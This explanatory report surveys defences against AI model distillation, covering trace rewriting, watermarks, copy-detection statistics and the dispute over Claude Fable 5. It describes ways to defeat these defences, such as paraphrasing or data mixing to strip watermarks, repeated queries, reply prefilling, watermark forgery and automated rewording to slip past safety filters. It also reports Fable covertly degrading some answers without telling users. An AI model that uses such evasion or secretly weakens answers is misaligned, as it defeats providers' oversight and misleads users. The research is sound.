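In Dao and colleagues' tests, the larger Llama model scored 43.5 per cent before any distillation, so the rewritten traces seem to have destroyed most of its original ability. A distiller can't avoid this by deleting the reasoning, because training on answers alone did even more damage. However, a distiller who noticed the damage could return to the earlier version of the model, losing only the cost of the data.

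The teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8 to 91.6 per cent on GSM8K and by about 22 points on MATH, because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes. A company protecting its best model has no stronger model to rewrite its output, so the tests in which the teacher and rewriter were the same size are more realistic.

| Teacher | Rewriter | Teacher's accuracy, before and after rewriting | Student, normal traces | Student, rewritten traces |
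|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 120 billion | 88.8%, 91.6% | 57.7% | 8.6% |
| 7 billion | 20 billion | 88.8%, 89.3% | 57.7% | 23.6% |
| 7 billion | 7 billion | 88.8%, 88.1% | 57.7% | 30.2% |
| 120 billion | 120 billion | 93.5%, 93.3% | 54.5% | 19.9% |

Even in those tests, the teacher lost less than one point and the student lost at least 27. By contrast, antidistillation sampling reduced the teacher's accuracy more than the student's in Dao and colleagues' experiment.

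An independent test found a smaller effect. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, a 7-billion-parameter student and 1,000 queries on a mixture of subjects. Trace rewriting harmed students more consistently than antidistillation sampling or DOGe did, but the harm was modest. The larger student and the wider range of subjects may explain the smaller effect.

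The effect on readers is also uncertain. Ma and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite score 150 traces for coherence, naturalness and readability. The rewritten traces averaged 3.83 out of 5, compared with 4.01 for the originals and 2.71 for antidistillation sampling. But a language model can process dense jargon more easily than most people can, and the best-performing instruction is designed to make traces hard for non-specialists to follow. Customers would also wait longer, because rewriting can't start until the trace is finished, and the provider would pay to generate the reasoning twice.

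The provider can't avoid that cost by telling the teacher to write obscurely in the first place. When the team tried this, students trained on the resulting traces scored within three points of those trained on normal traces, though the small teacher may have followed the instruction badly.

### Planting a made-up fact

A watermark does not prevent copying. It gives the owner a way to show afterwards that a student trained on the owner's outputs.

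Ma and colleagues created a watermark by having the rewriter insert a meaningless equation, "x137 = 666", into one in ten traces. A student that trains on these traces memorises the equation. The owner can later prompt a suspected copy with "x137 =" and check whether it outputs 666.

With five queries per trial, this detected an 8-billion-parameter Llama student in all 100 trials and the Qwen student in 98. It detected the 3-billion-parameter Llama student in only 55 trials with five queries, but in 99 with 20. The only false alarms were for the undistilled version of the larger Llama model, in 2 of 100 trials with 20 queries. An older watermark based on swapping synonyms detected the same Llama student in 94 trials but also raised a false alarm in 76.

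A longer target would reduce false alarms. If an unrelated model answered 666 once in every 1,000 attempts, 20 queries would produce at least one match about 2 per cent of the time. A random 12-digit number would almost never come up by chance. The trials also tested the same few undistilled models repeatedly, so the results can't establish how often false alarms would occur among the many models other companies have built.

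The watermark shows an irrelevant equation to one customer in ten. A distiller might also notice the same odd string recurring across thousands of traces. The team assumed that the distiller doesn't know what to look for, and showed that the owner can choose other phrases, such as "My teacher = Canada Goose", which worked about as well.

### How a bias in word choice reaches the student

Most text watermarks spread a faint pattern over many words. In one common design, a secret key and the last few words determine a "green list", which might contain a quarter of the vocabulary, and the teacher slightly favours words on it. The list changes with the preceding words, so a reader sees nothing unusual, but someone with the key can reconstruct each list and count the green words.

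Suppose the green list after "the cat" includes "slept" but not "dozed". The teacher then generates "slept" slightly more often than it otherwise would, and a student trained on its text learns to do the same. After "the dog", the list is different. The student's bias therefore appears only after word sequences that were in its training data.

In 2020 Sablayrolles and colleagues showed that specially altered images leave a detectable trace in any image classifier trained on them, and called such data "radioactive". Other researchers then developed watermarks for language services, including the one based on synonyms. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed that ordinary text watermarks also pass to student models, and developed tests with a known false-alarm rate.

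### Testing a suspected copy

The test starts from the null hypothesis, which is that the suspect's word choices have nothing to do with the owner's key. If that is true, each word has a probability γ of being green, where γ is the green list's share of the vocabulary. Suppose G of the n words scored are green. The p-value is the probability of finding at least that many by chance:

p = P(X ≥ G), where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability γ

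Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a simpler formula that gives an upper limit, where g is the observed green share G/n:

p ≤ exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

For example, suppose the green list covers 25 per cent of the vocabulary and 27 per cent of the suspect's words are green.

| Words scored | False-alarm probability | Upper limit from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8% | 45% |
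| 5,000 | 0.06% | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.0002% | 0.03% |

A two-point excess of green-list words is weak evidence of a watermark in 1,000 words of text, but in 10,000 words it would occur by chance only about once in 400,000 tests. This is why Ma and colleagues, who allowed at most 20 queries in their comparison, found almost no trace of a green-list watermark in the Llama students.

The owner has to ask questions that resemble the material the suspect probably trained on, since the bias is absent elsewhere. The owner must also count each combination of words only once, or a phrase that the suspect often repeats would look like many independent pieces of evidence.

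The p-value applies to a single test. An owner who checks 300 innocent models and accuses every one with a p-value below 1 per cent will accuse about three of them.

Tests are more sensitive when the owner has the suspect's weights. Sander and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 14 million tokens, of which 5 per cent carried the watermark. They ran watermarked text through this student model, recorded which word it predicted next, and obtained a p-value below 1 in 100,000. The test worked even when only one in 1,000 of the teacher's stored answers had gone into the student, so a provider would not need to know which accounts belonged to the distiller. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot all publish open models, so this kind of test is possible on those models.

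Xu and colleagues tried to strengthen the bias by adapting antidistillation sampling. An ordinary watermark raises the score of every green word equally. Theirs adjusts each word according to the probability q that a stand-in student gives it:

adjustment = q × (1 − L) for a green word, and −q × L for any other

Here L is the total probability of all the green words. If the stand-in gives "so" 0.6, "now" 0.3 and "next" 0.1, and the last two are green, then L is 0.4 and the adjustments are −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06. The method concentrates on words the student is likely to use. On GSM8K it lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 without further reducing the teacher's accuracy. A 1 per cent chance of a false alarm is still weak support for an accusation of theft.

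### A detector that compares keys

When the owner can see only a suspect's text, the signal is much harder to find. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a detector for this case at Meta. It takes the suspect's answers and calculates the direction in which training on them would push the parameters of a small separate model. It does the same for text that the teacher writes with the real key and with 999 decoy keys. After removing the directions that unwatermarked models share, it ranks the keys by how closely their directions match the suspect's:

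p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key) ÷ 1,000

If the real key comes first, p is 0.001. To reach a p of one in a million, the owner would have to generate teacher text with 999,999 decoys.

The team tested 1,200 student models of 24 designs, each trained on 1,900 maths traces. The watermark's pattern depended on one, two or three preceding tokens. The table shows how many student models each detector caught at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

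| Preceding tokens | New detector | Sander and colleagues' text-only test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 45% | 1% |

Most of the student models the detector missed had learned little maths. Further reinforcement learning did not hide the watermark, but further fine-tuning on clean data made it considerably harder to detect. The owner also has to guess which skill the distiller copied. In one test with a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the detector identified every maths student model when it used similar maths problems, but only 14 per cent with GSM8K problems and 5 per cent with programming questions.

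### Claude's watermark

Anthropic now watermarks Claude's text to comply with the European Union's AI Act. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the method as a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. When two words would work equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey", the method chooses between them using a secret key and the preceding words instead of an ordinary random number. This favours neither word overall, so it should not affect quality.

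Student models can still inherit watermarks of this type. *TextSeal* (2026) found that SynthID and two other schemes survived distillation from reasoning traces, and Chang and colleagues' detector also worked on SynthID.

The watermark would have limited value against the campaigns of 2026. Anthropic introduced it in August, after the campaigns the company disclosed in February and June. It is also weaker in computer code, one of the distillers' main targets, because code allows fewer choices between words. It contains nothing that identifies a customer, so it could not connect a student model to a particular fraudulent account.

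### Paraphrasing and mixing

A distiller can try to remove a watermark by rewording the teacher's text before training. Liu and colleagues tested this on the watermark that Sander and colleagues had studied. An automatic paraphraser weakened the watermark and lowered the student's average accuracy from 58.1 to 56.1 per cent. Translating the text into French and back weakened it further but lowered accuracy to 48.6 per cent. Both methods made the student's answers much less like the teacher's, but a distiller who wants accuracy would probably accept the two-point loss from paraphrasing.

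The signals were unreliable even before any rewording. The method from *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* often left no detectable trace in the benchmark's student models. The benchmark did not include *ReasMark* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a watermark designed to attribute a model's reasoning to its source after distillation.

*Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) reports that targeted paraphrasing completely removed inherited watermarks. Correcting the student's word choices after training also removed them completely, and it preserved what the student had learned from the teacher.

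Ma and colleagues' planted equation was harder to remove. It survived paraphrasing, as well as a method designed to remove statistical watermarks and a filter that deleted the text around every equals sign. All three also made the student worse at maths. However, the paraphraser was a simple off-the-shelf tool. A capable language model told to delete irrelevant statements would probably remove "x137 = 666" and keep the reasoning.

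Mixing in other data is easier still. Chang and colleagues' detector did no better than chance when 10 per cent or less of the training traces carried a three-token watermark, and identified over 90 per cent of students only when the share reached 75 per cent. By the formula for the upper limit, if mixing cuts the excess of green words from 2 points to 0.2, the owner needs 100 times as many words for the same p-value. A developer with 20 billion tokens of fine-tuning data could take 2 billion from Claude and stay at 10 per cent, although a watermark may be easier to detect in billions of tokens than in the 1,900 traces the team used.

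### False claims and innocent exposure

A dishonest owner could use the same tests to accuse an innocent rival. If the owner tried 1,000 keys on an unrelated model, at least one would have a 63 per cent chance of giving a p-value below 0.001 by luck. The owner could then present that key as the real one. Planted facts allow a similar trick, since an accuser can question a rival's model until it gives an odd answer, then claim to have planted that answer. Owners could guard against suspicion of either trick by depositing the key or planted fact with an independent party before they release the watermarked text.

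Watermarks can also be forged. In *DITTO*, An, Park and colleagues (2025) distilled a watermarked teacher and used the watermark signal the student had inherited to produce new text with the teacher's watermark. They worried that a forger could make harmful text appear to come from a trusted company. Forged text could also end up in another developer's training data and make that developer appear to have distilled the teacher.

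Even a genuine match shows only that the teacher's text reached the student. People publish chatbot answers online, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* notes that the watermark stays in text when someone copies it elsewhere. Contractors hired to write training examples sometimes use chatbots without telling the developer. A company could therefore train on watermarked text without querying the teacher or breaking its terms.

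The strength of the signal gives some indication of whether a student model was exposed to watermarked text by accident. Chang and colleagues' detector misses small amounts of watermarked text, so a positive result makes accidental exposure less likely. Sander and colleagues' open-weight test can detect watermarked text that makes up only 5 per cent of the training data, an amount a developer might have picked up by accident. An owner could also plant a different phrase in its answers to each group of suspicious accounts. If a student reproduced one of these phrases, its training data probably came from the corresponding accounts, though it might have passed through a reseller or data broker first.

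The proof also comes only after the distiller has finished training, because the owner can't test the student without querying it or obtaining its weights. A company that keeps the student for its own engineers can avoid the test. The evidence has no effect unless a court, a government or the distiller's customers act on it.

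## Tests of the defences against attackers who adapt

Developers of output-altering defences have mostly tested them against an attacker who sends each question once and trains on the answers. Libon and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, point out that the main tests of antidistillation sampling, DOGe and trace rewriting all assumed such an attacker. Real distillers can clean their data, repeat questions or train the student further. Other researchers who allowed for these tactics in 2026 usually found less protection than the developers had reported, although some of their tests lacked a proper baseline.

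### What to compare a student with

Suppose a defence cuts a student's score from 70 to 65 per cent. To judge that result, a reader also needs to know what the distiller could have achieved without the protected teacher. The distiller could have spent the same money on reinforcement learning, on examples written by people, or on answers from a model whose owner permits distillation. The value of the protected teacher is

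gain = score with the teacher's outputs − best score at the same cost without them

If a student scores 70 when distilled from the undefended teacher and 65 when distilled from the defended one, the harm to the distiller depends on their best alternative to the teacher. If the alternative would have scored 60, the undefended teacher would have added 10 points, and the defence removes half of that gain. If the alternative would have scored 69, the teacher would have added only one point. A distiller who tests the student and finds that it scores 65 will then discard the data and use the alternative, losing one point of accuracy and the money spent on the data. The distiller never has to lose more accuracy than the undefended teacher would have added, however badly the student does.

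In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, researchers in Oxford and Tübingen trained small models on the same maths questions by distillation, by reinforcement learning, or by one followed by the other. The table shows the models' average scores on three maths tests.

| Student | Before training | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Both | Gain from the teacher |
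|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% | 6.2 points |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% | 6.8 points |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% | 1.3 points |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% | 0.5 points |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% | 0.5 points |

The teacher helped the Llama model much less when the model was also trained with reinforcement learning. Distillation alone raised its score by 17.6 points, but distilling first added only 6.2 points to the 22.1 gained from reinforcement learning without a teacher. The resources used were not quite equal, because the students in the "both" column also needed the teacher's answers and an extra round of training, though reinforcement learning usually takes most of the computing power. The teachers had at most 14 billion parameters,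 and a leading commercial model would probably add more to the score.

### When a defence counts as broken

Libon and colleagues argue that nobody can judge whether a defence works without specifying the attacker. They describe an attacker by how many queries it can send, how many different questions it has, and what the API lets it do, such as see token probabilities. They set no limit on what the attacker does on its own computers, because the provider can't prevent it.

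Under this approach, a defence is broken if an attacker working within those limits can train a student about as good as one trained on the undefended teacher. A defence also fails if it ruins the service for honest users, so the team focused on settings where the teacher kept at least 70 per cent accuracy.

They applied this to antidistillation sampling, using the models and the 5,231 school maths problems from the original study. At the stronger settings, a student trained on the raw outputs did worse than it had before distillation. Simple cleaning of the text, with no extra queries, lifted the student above its starting level at all five settings tested. With twice as many queries as problems, the student recovered almost fully at the three weakest settings.

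To decide how many queries an attacker should get, the team looked at honest users. Someone who needs a correct answer from a degraded model will ask again when the answer is wrong, and an attacker can do the same:

queries = problems × average number of tries an honest user needs for a correct answer

If every try had an independent 70 per cent chance of success, the average would be about 1.4 tries per problem and the attacker would get about 7,500 queries. The true average is higher because some problems take many tries. With a budget set this way, the student recovered almost completely at the stronger settings too. A provider would also struggle to treat repeated questions as suspicious, because its own defence gives honest customers a reason to repeat them.

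The defence is also weaker when an API lets customers supply the opening words of the model's reply. This option raised the student's accuracy by about five more points, and with larger budgets it nearly cancelled the defence at all five strengths. DeepSeek's API offers the option, while Anthropic removed it from Claude with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

The attacker in these tests could tell which answers were wrong because the maths problems came with solutions. A distiller who asks open-ended questions has no solutions to check the answers against. The defence also made the attacker send more queries, which helps somewhat when the provider bans accounts quickly. If bans add $20 to the cost of each million tokens, an attacker who needs twice as many tokens pays $40 in ban costs to get the training data that one million tokens would otherwise have provided. Honest customers also pay more if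 they have to repeat their questions.

### Students that choose what to learn from

*The Distillation Game* tested antidistillation sampling against a student that gave more weight to the most useful examples. The student sent no extra queries and did not rewrite the teacher's text. The researchers also tested their own defence, Product-of-Experts, which needs less computation. It blends the teacher's word probabilities with those of a small model, so the teacher is less likely to choose words that only a more capable model would be likely to produce. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

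| Defence | Teacher | Naive student | Selective student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the naive student's score by 23 points but the selective student's by only about 5, the same drop as the teacher's. Its apparent advantage over Product-of-Experts, which takes less compute, disappeared. Honest users waited almost three times as long for answers, and a language model rated the resulting reasoning harder to check than the reasoning from Product-of-Experts. On the harder MATH problems, the naive student scored 9 per cent with either defence and the selective student 13, compared with 15 without a defence.

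How much the naive student gained by reaching 34 per cent depends on its starting score. In this study, the Llama student scored under 1 per cent on GSM8K before training. The same model started much higher in the tests by Libon and colleagues, which is why the stronger settings could push it below its starting level. The scoring rules may explain the difference, since an untrained model may know how to solve a problem but not give its answer in the expected form. Measured from 1 per cent, the naive student kept more than half of the gain that ordinary distillation would have produced, but with a much higher starting score it would have kept less or even lost ground.

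A student can sometimes avoid a defence by training only on the final answers. *ADS-C* (2026) adapts antidistillation sampling to image classifiers that return a probability for each category. The defence changes the probabilities but never the label, which is the most probable category, so honest users who want only the label lose nothing. A student trained only on the labels also learns exactly as much as it would from an undefended classifier, so the defence removes only the extra benefit of having the probabilities.

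This approach works much less well for maths. In *The Distillation Game*, a student trained on questions and answers without reasoning scored only 3.4 per cent on GSM8K.

The Oxford and Tübingen researchers tried further training instead. They used antidistillation sampling at strengths that lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 per cent of its normal level. After reinforcement learning, students from the two weaker settings almost matched one trained on the undefended teacher. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage to the students, and it had made the teacher nearly useless. However, this experiment used the smallest Qwen model, which gained only 1.3 points on average from the undefended teacher, so there was little room for any defence to show a benefit.

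### DistillGuard

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang compared simpler defences that a provider can apply after the model has written its answer. One paraphrases every answer, another replaces some answers with plausible wrong ones, and others cut long answers short or remove the reasoning. Jiang tested each defence with the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, which trained on 10,000 answers about maths, programming and general requests.

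The table shows five of the ten conditions. The last column is the teacher's own maths score with the defence on, which indicates how much the defence worsens answers for honest users. An AI judge marked conversation out of 10.

| Defence | Student's maths | Student's coding | Student's conversation | Teacher's maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Strongest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72.2% |
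| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60.0% |
| Answers cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68.2% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |

Paraphrasing did not protect the teacher and sometimes broke its code. At the strongest setting, the teacher's coding score fell from 98.8 to about 87 per cent. Giving wrong answers to 30 per cent of questions lowered the student's maths score by only 1.2 points, and customers would not tolerate that many errors. The tests used 500 maths problems and 164 coding problems, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

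Removing the reasoning was the only measure with a large effect, and only in maths. Jiang suggests that a student model can still learn to code without the reasoning because a finished program already contains the logic of the solution. Coding is one of the skills that commercial distillers most want.

The fall in the teacher's score from 78.4 to 12.6 per cent when the reasoning was removed is harder to interpret. Deleting the working from a finished solution should not affect whether the answer is correct, so the deletion step may have damaged or lost many of the answers. If so, the student trained on bad data, and a provider that removed the reasoning cleanly might do less harm to both its customers and the student.

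Jiang tested only a naive attacker, arguing that a defence that fails against a naive attacker will also fail against a better one. But the study does not give the student's scores before training. The student was already a capable chatbot, so it may have owed little of its 67.8 per cent to the teacher, in which case even a perfect defence would barely have changed the score. Jiang says the student without access to the reasoning did much worse than it had before distillation, so a distiller who noticed would have gone back to the original model.

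### Defences that withhold the reasoning

Trace rewriting initially seemed to withstand adaptive attacks. Ma and colleagues found that the student model performed even worse when attackers paraphrased the rewritten traces or gave some parts of them more weight in training.

*The Distillation Game* later examined the rewritten GSM8K traces that Ma and colleagues had published. Rewriting had cut the median trace from 240 words to 2, and about 72 per cent of the rewritten traces had five words or fewer. Traces that short contain little beyond the answer, which would explain why paraphrasing them didn't help. It would also explain why the Llama student scored only 8.6 per cent after training on rewritten traces, not far above the 3.4 per cent the same model scored in *The Distillation Game*'s own test after training on answers alone.

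If the published traces are typical, the defence mostly hides the reasoning, including from customers who want to check an answer. This is hard to reconcile with the good readability scores that Ma and colleagues reported, unless those scores came from a different set of traces.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* describes a more selective defence, which deletes ten influential sentences from each trace. Its developers let an attacker ask every question four times and choose the best response. This recovered about three points of accuracy against antidistillation sampling but none against the deletions, because asking again is less useful when every response lacks important steps. Honest users also receive these incomplete explanations. No independent group has yet repeated the test.

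The strongest evidence against hiding the reasoning comes from the Oxford and Tübingen researchers. They trained one Llama student with 3 billion parameters on material derived from the answers and reasoning summaries that a model normally returns, and another on the full reasoning. When the teacher was an open model, the student trained on the full reasoning did better at first, but after reinforcement learning the two were almost level on the harder maths tests. Both beat a student trained only with reinforcement learning.

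The results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as teachers. The researchers reported their findings to the companies, which approved their publication.

These results make it more likely that further training would shrink the 8.6-point advantage of full reasoning over summaries in Anthropic's programming test, but they do not show that the advantage would disappear. The useful reasoning in software problems may be much longer than in a maths exercise, and a summary may omit more of it. The researchers also avoided the companies' most capable models, partly for safety reasons.

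### One defence against several attacks

In October 2026 Liu and colleagues published a benchmark that covers the whole course of an extraction attack, from choosing the questions to examining the finished student. It includes ten defences and six ways of training a student. The main defence tests used a large Qwen teacher, a student about a tenth of its size and 1,000 queries.

They tried three of the training methods against each defence. In the simplest, the student imitates the teacher's replies. In another, the attacker starts with a few questions and generates follow-ups from the answers. The third trains the student to prefer the teacher's replies to its own. The table shows the student's average accuracy on six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

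| Training method | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| Follow-up questions | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| Preference training | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the score of the student trained on follow-up questions by 3.5 points but slightly raised the score of the one trained on preferences. No other result in the table changed by much more than a point. A provider can't choose how a distiller trains, so a defence that works against only one method gives little security. The benchmark also doesn't measure how much these defences harmed the teacher's answers.

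The results may be weak partly because the students had little to learn from the teacher. In separate tests without defences, a Llama student with 8 billion parameters scored 60.7 per cent after imitating 100 answers and 60.5 per cent after imitating 10,000. A hundred times more data did not raise the score, so the student probably gained very little from the teacher. The defence tests used a different student, one that had not yet learned to follow instructions, but the benchmark doesn't report its score before training either.

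The detectors' performance also depended on the attack. MMD, which compares the meaning of requests with normal traffic, flagged all 20 batches of follow-up questions but none of the 20 batches from the imitation attack, whose questions came mostly from real chatbot logs. Two of the benchmark's creators had helped develop MMD, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. However, the benchmark used batches of only 50 requests, far fewer than the 1,500 in their earlier study. PRADA's false-positive rate of 25 per cent is even less certain, because it represents one mistake in four normal batches.

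Tests for identifying copied models produced some worrying errors. Sander and colleagues' watermark test gave a p-value of about 1 in 38 million for a student trained on the follow-up method's answers, even though those answers contained no watermark. Adding the watermark hardly changed the result, so something else must have caused the signal. An owner relying on this test could have very confidently made a false accusation.

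DuFFin, a method that needs no watermark, compares a suspect model's answers to 508 questions with the teacher's. It should rate distilled students as more similar to the teacher than models not distilled from it, but it did so in only 2 of 12 pairings, which is worse than guessing. Three of the four comparison models were other Qwen models, so they may have resembled the teacher for reasons unrelated to distillation.

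### Small students and public tests

The students in all these experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer, while Moonshot's and Alibaba's leading models are many times larger. The defences could work better or worse against larger students. A larger student may already know enough to ignore a damaged example, which would weaken a defence. But it may also be better at learning whatever pattern the defence has added, and it may have less to gain from the teacher.

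Most of the evidence comes from public maths problems. Researchers like them because a computer can mark the answers, but this also helps the attacker, who can discard mistakes and use the answer key for reinforcement learning. Programming offers some of the same advantages because tests can check the code. Research questions and requests for business advice seldom have an answer key, so an attacker may not notice when a defence has made those answers worse.

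Public problems also appear widely online, so a student may have been trained on them before the experiment. That would raise its starting score and make the teacher seem less valuable. A newly written set of long programming tasks would be closer to what the commercial distillers collected. To measure protection on these tasks, researchers would need to train three copies of the same large student at equal cost, one with the defended teacher, one with the undefended teacher and one with no teacher.

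## Silently worse answers: the dispute over Claude Fable 5

A distiller who knows that a provider has altered its answers can clean the data, repeat the questions or train the student further, so providers have a reason to keep such changes secret. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model that secretly gave worse answers to one narrow group of requests, but dropped the secrecy within two days.

Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9 with a 319-page system card, a document describing a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. On page 13, Anthropic disclosed that Fable would give weaker answers to some requests about building advanced AI without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. Anthropic expected the weaker answers to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, mostly from fewer than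 0.1 per cent of organisations.

Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several of them. Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect told reporters it felt as if Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research.

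Late on June 10 Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Fable would now pass these requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and notify the user. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) confirms that the company had launched the hidden safeguard, which some news reports described as only a plan.

### What the safeguard targeted

WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible* (2026) mistakenly described the hidden safeguard as a defence against distillation. Fable had a separate distillation filter, which was visible from the start. Anthropic's launch post said that requests flagged as distillation would go to Opus 4.8 and that users would be told, and Axios reported the handover the same day. The original system card also contrasted the hidden safeguard with the visible ones for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation.

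The hidden safeguard covered "frontier LLM development", or work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples were building pre-training systems, building the infrastructure that spreads training across many machines, and designing chips for machine learning.

An engineer who asks how to divide a training run among 10,000 chips wants advice and may never train a model on the reply. A distiller wants replies to use as training data and can collect them on any subject, including ordinary programming. Anthropic forbids both, but they need different filters because the subject of a request can reveal the engineer's purpose, while a distiller may be detectable only from a pattern across many requests.

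Anthropic's main stated concern was that Fable could speed up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worried about most were also the most willing to break those terms. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that a spokesperson also mentioned national security, saying, for example, that the company did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries improve their chips. Lambert suspected a commercial motive, and argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the measure had more to do with protecting Anthropic's lead than with safety.

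### How Fable's answers got worse

Anthropic said it might change the prompt before the model read it, use steering vectors, or fine-tune a small set of parameters and use them only for flagged requests. Steering vectors are lists of numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. According to a passage of the original card quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Fable would otherwise behave normally and still try to help.

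According to Anthropic, early prototypes of this defence made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, and the model appeared distressed as a result. The company then tracked signs of distress, and the version it launched did not increase them. Repeated failures could also have alerted the people Anthropic hoped to mislead.

### The case for secrecy

The arguments about secrecy apply to distillation filters too, because an attacker learns from a notice which requests the filter catches. The attacker can then reword a blocked request, send it again, and keep the versions that get through. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that software can automate this. The UK's AI Security Institute published a method that improves its prompts according to whether the filter flags them, and this method can defeat some of Anthropic's filters.

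Suppose a distiller wants 10,000 good answers, and 5 per cent of its attempts get past the filter. If the provider openly blocks the rest, the distiller needs about 200,000 attempts but knows which 10,000 answers to keep. If the provider secretly weakens the rest instead, the distiller seems to have all it needs after 10,000 attempts, but about 9,500 of the answers are bad. If it can't tell which ones, it pays for the data and the training and gets a worse student model.

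Readers of the LessWrong essay disagreed about whether a serious attacker would be fooled. One thought Chinese developers would learn to recognise the weakened answers within hours and then treat them as refusals. Another replied that this would be difficult for someone who had never seen the model's full ability on the subject. The difficulty probably depends on the task. A distiller can run a program to see whether it works, or compare Fable's answer with one from Opus 4.8, but bad advice on chip design is much harder to spot. Anthropic had also announced the safeguard, so attackers knew to look for it.

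Anthropic's own explanation focused more on speed and honest users. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quoted by Willison (2026), includes a statement in which the company argued that visible safeguards take time to make robust because attackers can probe them. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives. In the rest of the statement, which appears in a Hacker News post by frb, *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible would cause more false positives while it improved its classifiers.

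The reasoning is plausible. If attackers can test a filter to find what it lets through, the provider has to block a wide range of requests similar to the ones it wants to stop, including harmless ones. But Anthropic published no false-positive rate for either version of this safeguard. The figure of 0.03 per cent counts every affected request, whether or not it was flagged correctly.

Fable's biology filter shows how broad a visible filter can be. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch and expected many false positives. It did so mainly because harmless and dangerous biology overlap, so this example is weak evidence of how many extra mistakes come from making a filter visible to users.

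### The case against secrecy

A customer whom the hidden safeguard flagged by mistake would presumably have paid Fable's normal price, twice that of Opus, for an answer that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. The customer could lose far more by building on a bad design or searching for a fault in the wrong place. A customer who was notified could appeal, rephrase the question or use another company's model.

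Users can't be relied on to notice the difference themselves. After the reversal, one reader of the LessWrong essay was using Fable to check the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper when the system switched to Opus 4.8. The reader thought its work was still good and would not have known about the switch without the notice.

The essay adds that complaints from users helped Anthropic make its earlier filters more accurate. Users can't report mistakes they can't see, so with a hidden filter, the company loses this information and some of the pressure to improve. The company could also widen the filter without anyone outside noticing.

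Outside evaluators face a similar problem, because they can't tell a weak model from a restricted one. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a programming test, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 per cent and Fable 5 scored 84.3, although both are the same underlying model. Anthropic could explain the gap because it knew that visible safety filters had interrupted 20.9 per cent of Fable's attempts and that Opus 4.8 had taken over from there. If the filters had been hidden, an outside evaluator would have seen only the lower score.

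Anthropic had said that the safeguard would not affect the vast majority of coding work, but one safety researcher and several colleagues still became very reluctant to use Fable. They also train and modify language models, and they could not tell whether their projects counted as frontier development.

Mowshowitz considers this suspicion the decisive objection. He accepts that Anthropic had good reasons to restrict the model and that secrecy let it restrict fewer requests. But if the safeguard acts on 0.03 per cent of requests and users worry about 3 per cent, they suspect a hundred times as many requests as it affects. He would prefer a visible downgrade in 0.3 per cent of cases. The 3 and 0.3 per cent figures are only illustrations, but the researchers' reaction supports his point.

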